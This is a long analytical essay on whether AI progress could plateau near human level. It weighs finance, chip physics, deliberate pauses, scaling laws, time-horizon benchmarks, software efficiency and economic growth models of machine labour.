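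Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit growth. The Information disagrees and calls capital the main bottleneck, since the data centres that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost about $7 trillion. In the Anthropic case, lenders were willing, and the rise in Anthropic's revenue to $47 billion a year by May 2026 justified their confidence. But the guarantees only shift the risk to companies such as Google, whose own free cash flow has turned negative. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the borrowers and their guarantors would get into financial difficulty at the same time.

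On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record of a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared delays to data centres as well as poor returns. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reached a record high. A shortage of credit would hurt companies like this first, because they have no large profits from other businesses.

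Nvidia's chip sales, however, were still growing quickly. Its revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year before, and its data centre revenue rose 110%. If its chips improved at the average rate for the market, Nvidia sold about three times as much computing power as a year earlier. Those sales came before the worst of the fall in share prices, so they are not evidence that investors' fears were wrong. The company's forecast is better evidence because it came twelve days after the crash. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a quarterly rise of 12%, down from 20% in the October quarter. But customers order chips many months ahead, so a shortage of money would not show up in Nvidia's revenue until 2027.

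In the longer run, the size of the economy matters more to the growth of AI computing power than investor sentiment does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its hardware. They had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production.

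For computing power to keep quadrupling then, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Even if spending grew by only 70% a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, or about 4% of world output. That is conceivable if AI is earning trillions by then. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so $1 trillion of equipment has to earn about $170 billion a year to cover its purchase price, before any running costs or profit. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in a little over $70 billion a year by the spring of 2026. Some of the equipment also earns money in other ways, such as choosing advertisements.

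*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much growth in computing power would slow if spending stopped growing. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the essay projected a cost of $22–28 billion for 2026. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it calls impossible unless AI has become a huge commercial success. Once spending levels off, computing power would grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

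Commenters argued that this overstates the slowdown, because Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of making its chips and would have to cut prices if demand stopped growing. The essay's author replied that price cuts could shorten the 22-year wait by at most about three years. One reader expected chip production to keep expanding and estimated later growth at 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to 17 years. Either way, growth would be much slower than now. Finance seems most likely to end the present pace, some time around 2028 to 2030, and the date depends almost entirely on how much AI earns.

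### The end of shrinking and the floor on energy

If spending stopped growing, growth in computing power would depend on better chips, which cannot improve forever. For decades, engineers made transistors cheaper and more efficient by shrinking them. The smallest parts are now a few dozen atoms across. At that size, electrons leak through barriers that should stop them, and since about 2005 engineers have not been able to lower the voltage much with each new generation. Names for chip generations, such as "2 nanometres", no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.

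Shrinking transistors explains only a small part of the growth in AI computing power. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used for leading models rose 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Doubling the number of transistors every two years would have given a 45-fold increase. The rest came from higher spending, longer training runs, and chips designed for AI. Some of those improvements will run out too. For example, chip designers have roughly doubled speed each time they halved the number of bits used to store each number, from 32 to 16, 8 and now 4, but few halvings are left.

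Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, says that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses about 700 watts to do 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules for each. One operation on 16-bit numbers involves something like a thousand erasures inside the circuit, so the floor for an operation is about 3 × 10^−18 joules. The H100 is some 240,000 times above it.

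If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the energy floor about 37 years after the H100 went on sale in 2022. They will have to stop earlier because a switch using so little energy would make constant errors from heat. If reliable switches need a hundred times the floor, there is room for a 2,400-fold improvement over the H100, which would take about 23 years. Reversible computers could in theory avoid the floor by never erasing anything, but nobody has built a useful one. The floor is no obstacle in this decade or the next, though ordinary engineering problems could well stall chip-making long before chips reach it.

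### Stopping on purpose

People could also decide to stop the growth. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Two years later, training Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4 had.

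Compute is easier to restrict than most parts of AI development because a handful of companies make the chips and the data centres are enormous. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, using little more than satellite images, permits and company statements. Governments could surely find more. About 72% of AI computing power is in the US and 10% is in China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of it. The US already restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and these controls seem to have had an effect. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, for instance, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

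A fixed cap on training compute would not stop AI from becoming more capable. If software keeps getting three times as efficient each year, the same cap would allow 81 times as much effective compute after four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady, and enforcement would get harder because smaller data centres are easier to hide.

Local opposition has been more effective than calls for a pause. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that American voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterms. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that the US expected to add in 2028. But when additions grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of them sets the trend back by only about five months. Companies could also build elsewhere. Such limits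 would have to spread to many more places and last for years to cause anything like a plateau.

### Would any of these limits bind at human level?

Limits on power supply, chip production and construction speed are unrelated to human ability, so they could hold AI near human level only if they happened to take effect just as AI reached it. They would also slow the growth of computing power without stopping it, since even constant spending buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

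There is also no sign that physics limits computers to roughly the brain's speed or energy efficiency. Colossus 2 can already do about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second, which is 15,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for one brain. The brain runs on 20 watts, so by the same estimate it uses about 2 × 10^−16 joules per operation. The minimum calculated above is about 70 times lower, or about 70,000 times lower if we use Moravec's smaller estimate of the brain's computing power.

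Investors respond to what AI can do, but this makes a plateau at human level less likely. If AI never became reliable enough to do people's jobs, it might not earn enough to justify spending a trillion dollars a year, and the money would run out while AI was still below human level in most work. If AI did become that reliable, it could compete for the world's wages, which total more than $50 trillion a year, and developers would find it easier to raise money.

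Governments might instead halt AI development. The dangers of mass unemployment and of AI systems that their makers can no longer supervise would become obvious at around human level, so the public might insist on a halt at that point. It would be hard to maintain, because each government would worry that another was carrying on in secret, and better software would make cheating easier every year. Even so, a deliberate halt is the only limit discussed here that has a reason to take effect near human level in particular.

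## Does more computing keep buying capability, and what does better software add?

More compute matters only if it makes AI more capable. For language models, researchers have measured part of this relationship quite precisely. They train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, record how badly each one predicts new text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

### Scaling laws

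The usual measure of error is the loss. For each token, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a loss of 2.4 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%. A scaling law for compute has the form

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and researchers choose a and α to fit the data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, this factor is about 0.89, so that part falls by about 11%.

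Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law in 2020 with an exponent of about 0.05. It had no floor, and it implied that most extra compute should go to bigger models and relatively little to more text. Later researchers traced that implication to the small size of the test models and to details of how the team counted parameters and ran the training. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" law, which has largely replaced Kaplan's, has an exponent of 0.154 and implies that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

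| Exponent | Fall in error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times |

In the two lower rows, "error" means only the part of the loss above the floor. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9. With that floor and an exponent of 0.093, ten times the compute cuts a loss of 2.4 to 2.3. This raises the typical probability a model gives the right token from 9% to 10%, and no model could get it above 15%.

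The small fall in loss from ten times the compute can understate the gain in capability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or impossible to guess, so the few that decide whether a proof works or a program runs have little effect on it. Small gains in reliability also matter a great deal in long tasks. If one mistake ruins a task, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while one that fails 0.5% has an even chance of finishing 138, and one that fails 0.1% has an even chance of finishing 693.

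The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. On a test of 100-step tasks, a model that fails 2% of steps scores 13%, and one that fails 0.1% scores 90%. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some of the apparent jumps in AI ability come from how people score the tests. They also warn that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and that we can't infer which abilities a larger model will have from a scaling law for text prediction.

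### Training on results and reasoning for longer

Those laws cover only the text-prediction stage of training, and developers now use a lot of compute in two other ways. The first is reinforcement learning, which gives a model much less feedback for the same compute. A model gets a correction for every token in text prediction, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

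Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as the ones for text. On a fixed set of problems, the success rate must level off because it cannot exceed 100%, so developers need a supply of harder problems to keep benefiting from more compute.

The second use is reasoning at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in text-prediction compute. But the reasoning takes extra compute every time a user asks a question. Very large models also use more compute for each step of reasoning, so Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly than before.

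Extra thinking time is not enough by itself. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need about 35 times the compute to look one move further ahead. Genewein and colleagues point out that progress on such problems comes mainly from searching more cleverly, for example by learning which moves are worth examining.

### The chess-rating objection

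Chess is also the basis of a well-known argument that returns to computing diminish. The computer scientist Ed Felten made it in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Over more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' ratings rose only linearly. Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, with exponential growth in the inputs giving only linear growth in the result. He thought the same was true of most things people care about, such as health, which has improved far more slowly than computers.

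Felten was right about the chess record, and the loss formula shows a similar pattern. But the straight line in the chess record passed the level of the best human player around 2005 and continued at about the same slope. Diminishing returns mean that each further gain takes more computing than the last, but they are no reason to expect the gains to stop at human level.

The straight line also depends on the unit, because chess ratings are a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. Programs gained about 45 points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 30% a year, and Felten's line would be an exponential curve on a graph of odds.

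The objection holds only as a warning about the inputs. If computing power had grown by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, chess ratings would have risen more and more slowly. Steady progress in AI may likewise need exponential growth in compute or software efficiency, and neither can grow exponentially forever.

### A straight line and an exponential

The choice of unit also matters when comparing Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which rises in a straight line, with METR's time horizons, which grow exponentially. Epoch AI reports that the index has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

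A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Weak models score near zero on a hard test, and strong models score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch's index links the tests through models that have taken several of them. In the method that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, each model has a capability c, each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

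A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The unit is arbitrary, like a degree of temperature, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. But adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, as with chess ratings.

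METR starts from the time that tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used before the November update:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
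4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR measures time horizons in hours, which is not a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty, a steady rise in capability on Epoch's scale will produce exponential growth in time horizons. The measured rates fit this quite well. At the recent rates of 14 points and 3.3 doublings a year, one doubling corresponds to about 4 points. At the older rates of 6 points a year and a doubling every seven months, it corresponds to 3.5. Progress on both measures is about twice as fast as before, so the acceleration does not come from METR's choice of unit.

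The latest models do not show a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

### How far to trust the measurements

The rate of growth in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time as well.

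Long tasks are particularly hard to measure. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates (METR 2026). By March, the best models were succeeding at so many tasks that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR 2026). In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It addressed this in November by adding harder tasks, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

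A model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed about half the time across 27-hour jobs as a group, but its success rate on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, who may need much longer than a colleague who knows it well.

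The bigger gap is between these tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, where horizons also grew exponentially but from very different levels. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that models in the November tests were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

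Epoch's index has a similar weakness, because it can only combine existing benchmarks, and benchmarks made of quick, checkable questions are the easiest to build. Neither measure shows how often a model can work unsupervised, how well it handles people or physical objects, or what its work is worth.

### How much does better software add?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. In image recognition, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Their later work, which used many benchmarks, suggests a gain of about sixfold a year for modern models.

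New methods usually arrive with more compute, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. One of Ho's critics argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain by a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and replacing its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components had each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted total gain of 21.7-fold, but replacing all the components together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

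They found much of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. The Transformer's error fell faster with extra compute than that of the LSTM, the older design it replaced. If the old error falls as C^(−a) and the new one as C^(−b), the saving from switching is proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

which grows with compute whenever b is larger than a. At one level of error, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At a lower level of error, it needed a twenty-ninth. At the compute used for a typical notable model of 2023, the researchers' extrapolation gives

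352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. The same eleven years of research gave a developer with a large budget a gain over a hundred times larger.

The direction of this finding is more convincing than its size. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than current models, so applying the result to them requires a long extrapolation. Researchers have also had less practice at making large LSTMs perform well. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between the exponents is off by 25%. But the study left out better training data and stopped at 2023, before reasoning models. Some of those later gains may be available to small developers too.

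It also exposes a problem with any single figure for software progress. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. These models need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale, so their efficiency relative to a Transformer stays at about two. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM, an older design, rises by 63% a year as developers train them with more compute. A developer who already uses Transformers cannot gain by abandoning LSTMs again, so measured progress against an old method can be rapid even if there is no further progress from now on.

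### Falling prices for the same performance

Prices are another measure of efficiency, one that covers running a model as well as training it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Roodman and Bye (2026) add in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of any one level of performance falls fastest just after a model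 first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Better software cannot explain all of these price falls. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.5-fold a year. If more efficient software accounts for another threefold, a factor of about 2.9 remains. Some of that probably comes from competition, since the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium for a while. Investors may also be paying for part of the fall by covering AI companies' losses.

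*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust for quality. At a given quality, the price per token fell by about half in a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

Roodman tracks the cheapest model that can still do an old job, while Zhu follows the whole market, in which customers have been moving to models that run for longer on each question. Roodman's approach is more relevant to whether AI would plateau, because it shows how soon a new ability becomes cheap enough to use on a large scale. But Zhu found that the estimated yearly fall depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by two-thirds,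 though it hardly changed the ranking of models. Roodman's 13-fold figure rests on five benchmarks and may be just as sensitive to which ones are included.

Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so a small model can benefit from compute that the developer spent elsewhere. This could explain how a small, cheap model can equal an expensive one from the year before even if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, software gains depend on scale. The small model's low price therefore does not show that software can progress without large training runs.

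### Multiplying the factors

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). The software factor, 3, is the least certain. The table combines three estimates of it with two annual growth rates for physical compute: the 3.75-fold rate implied by their hardware and spending figures, and Epoch AI's fivefold rate for the largest training runs.

| Software gain each year | With 3.75-fold compute | With 5-fold compute | Range after five years |
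|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9-fold | 10.5-fold | 30,000 to 130,000 |
| 3-fold (Genewein and colleagues) | 11.25-fold | 15-fold | 180,000 to 760,000 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 22.5-fold | 30-fold | 5.8 million to 24 million |

After five years, the highest figure is 800 times the lowest. Even this range may understate the uncertainty. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons to estimate software progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

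Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, and Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that they are not. Suppose that spending stops growing, so that physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. If software still improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold. But if 88% of software progress (on a logarithmic scale) depends on growing compute, as in their reconstruction, software improves only about 1.5-fold a year and effective compute grows 2.3-fold. Effective compute would then take almost three years to grow tenfold, compared with one year now.

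### What if compute grows more slowly?

Whitfill and colleagues used a simple model to turn slower compute growth into slower growth in capability. They assumed that time horizons depend on effective training compute, and that software improves as researchers run more experiments, which also need compute. Ideas may get harder to find as software improves. In the long run,

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

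where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the percentage rise in software efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. A doubling time of seven months would become 14. Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly, with growth falling by 45% instead of 50%.

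Part of the model was tested on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes built with the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a fairly constant rate, with γ about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains showed some signs of shrinking for the largest models.

OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, implied that compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. Under those plans, the model predicted that AI would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If gains shrink as compute grows, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

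These dates are already outdated. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach that length around September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in June 2028, and at 14 months, at the end of 2029.

The recent acceleration also conflicts with the model's assumption that compute and time horizons both grow at constant rates. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, yet the growth rate of time horizons has almost doubled. With γ at 0.45, effective compute would have had to grow about 160-fold a year to explain this. More likely, a given increase in compute now lengthens time horizons more than it used to, because developers have been using compute to train models to reason and to solve the kind of programming problem that METR sets.

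Some of that gain may not repeat. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, developers could increase its compute much faster than their total compute. Reinforcement learning and related stages now use at least as much compute as text prediction, so they can grow only a little faster than the total. Time horizons could therefore go back to growing at roughly their old pace even if compute growth does not slow.

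A slower pace would still be far from a plateau. If effective compute grew only 2.3-fold a year, the pessimistic figure for flat spending, and γ stayed at 0.45, time horizons would double about every 22 months. Growth would stop only if hardware and software both stopped improving, or if extra compute stopped helping.

Progress could also slow less than Whitfill and colleagues predicted. They assumed that experiments, not researchers, limit software progress, but AI that does research could weaken that limit. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

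## Why would machines that replace labour raise economic growth?

AI could keep improving for years without making the economy grow any faster. Computers improved enormously in the twentieth century, while output per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Economists who expect AI to speed up growth argue that it could replace human workers, the one major input to production that investment cannot quickly increase.

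### What capital can do without more workers

In the standard growth model, output depends on capital, labour and technology. Capital is everything people make to produce more, such as machines and buildings. Each year's output can pay for new capital, so capital can grow as fast as the economy, but the supply of workers depends on births.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses laptops to illustrate the problem. The first laptops make people more productive, but after a while nobody is left to use another one. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, but a fixed share of all machines wears out every year. Eventually a country needs all its investment to replace worn-out machines, and further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

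How fast the returns fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that capital starts out earning a third of all income and that the number of workers never changes. With elasticity σ and r = 1 − 1/σ, the standard formula is

output = (K^r / 3 + 2/3)^(1/r)

where K is capital as a multiple of its starting level. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^(1/3).)

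| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the capital | Output with 10,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.50 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 21.5 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 1,156 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 34 times | 3,334 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, no amount of capital can raise output by more than half. Above 1, capital can drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at no more than 1 in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). They call AI "transformative" if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to keep the economy growing without more workers or better technology.

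### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to the ordinary model with as few other changes as possible. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do the same jobs.

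Investors buy machine workers only if the machines earn enough to cover both interest and the value they lose as computers get cheaper. If interest is 10% a year and computer prices fall by about 35% a year, a $100,000 machine has to earn about $45,000 in its first year. As long as people do the same work for less, nobody builds machine workers, and computers only make people more productive. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many machine workers as the economy can use.

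In both periods, output grows at the rate

(gA + α̃·gH − γ̃·gP) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here gA, gH and gP are the growth rates of technology, human population and computer prices. Before machine workers arrive, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. Afterwards α̃ = 0 and γ̃ = α + γ, because machines have taken over labour's share of production.

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes gP about −34.7%. Growth before machine workers is

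(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and growth afterwards is

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

| Who does the work | α̃ | γ̃ | Growth a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines, with a few jobs kept for people | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. Falling computer prices now affect 27% of production instead of 2%, which makes the numerator five times as large. The denominator halves because investment can now multiply more of the inputs.

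Hanson called his numbers conservative. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%. When he raised the exponents by a fifth and lowered technology growth to keep the starting growth rate about the same, output doubled in under six months.

The assumption about prices is less conservative. If computers and machine workers stopped getting cheaper, the formula would give growth of 4.3% after the change, compared with 2.9% before it. If their prices fell by 10% a year, growth would be 17%. At the recent pace for AI hardware, with a dollar buying 1.5 times as much each year, growth would be 52%. Chips have kept getting cheaper quickly, but many jobs also involve physical work, and the prices of robot arms and motors may not fall as fast. Hanson's model is therefore more convincing for office work than for the whole economy.

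He also assumed that factories could make new capital instantly. The US capital stock is worth roughly two and a half years of output, so increasing it by 45% in one year would take more than the country's entire output for that year. Growth could approach Hanson's rate only after cheap machine labour had made existing factories and equipment far more productive.

Wages in the model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, because an employer can always buy a machine instead. People could still become much richer if they owned a constant share of the capital. If they also wanted some services from other people, wages for those jobs would rise along with output.

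Hanson obtained similar results in a version where computers take over one type of job after another, so the change need not happen all at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The water covers the low ground slowly, but if many human jobs lie on a plateau, a small further rise floods them all.

In another version of the model, technology improves with experience, so faster growth also speeds up progress. Moving less than one percentage point of labour's share from people to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With a slightly larger shift, the model had no steady growth rate. Hanson preferred the version with fixed rates of progress, which is sensible because nobody can measure these shares to within a percentage point.

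### Growth from machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek separate the effect of automating production from the effect of automating research. In their simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

output = A × capital + B × labour

A says how much a machine can produce in a year compared with its own cost, or roughly how many machines a machine can build. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate of a mostly automated economy settles at

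s × A − d

With A fixed, this rate is constant. A shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce, so investment alone can keep the economy growing, even without new inventions. If A rises, the growth rate rises too. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

Trammell and Korinek expect growth to speed up dramatically unless people save very little or machines replicate slowly. The second condition is quite hard to meet. Suppose each machine does $50,000 worth of work a year, people save 20% of output, and 10% of machines wear out every year.

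| Cost of a machine | A | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0% |
| $50,000 | 1 | 10% |
| $25,000 | 2 | 30% |
| $12,500 | 4 | 70% |

To produce growth of 30% a year, a machine has to earn back its cost in six months. If people saved 40% of output, it could take a year. A machine that took several years to pay for itself could still be a good investment and put many people out of work, but it would not cause explosive growth.

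Machines can also become worth building without getting any better. As a country accumulates capital, wages rise and the return on ordinary equipment falls, so replacing a worker becomes more attractive. Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that if a country has about $420,000 of capital per worker, as the US does, and 70% of income goes to labour, a machine able to do any job would be worth building if it cost less than about $1 million. The limit would be lower for machines that wear out quickly. Full automation is therefore likely to come eventually if it is possible, although machines that cost close to the limit would do little for growth.

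Land and other natural resources limit this process, since investment cannot create more of them. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5%. If capital then takes over everything except that 5%, long-run growth is

gA / 0.05 = 20 × gA

compared with about 1.5 × gA today, when capital earns about a third of income. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20%. If technology stood still, scarce land would bring growth to a halt in the end. The 20% also describes where growth ends up, which may take a long time. With 5% of capital wearing out each year, closing half the gap to that rate would take around half a century, so growth in the first decades depends mainly on how quickly machines pay for themselves.

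The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models depend on a knife-edge assumption. If output rises with capital to the power α, growth stays constant only when α is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, returns diminish, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but it matters less over a few decades. If α is 0.95, increasing capital a hundredfold reduces output per unit of capital by only 21%. At α = 0.8 the reduction is 60%, which would seriously slow growth. The size of the slowdown depends on how far α is below 1, and the small share of income going to natural resources suggests that it would be close.

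### Earlier accelerations

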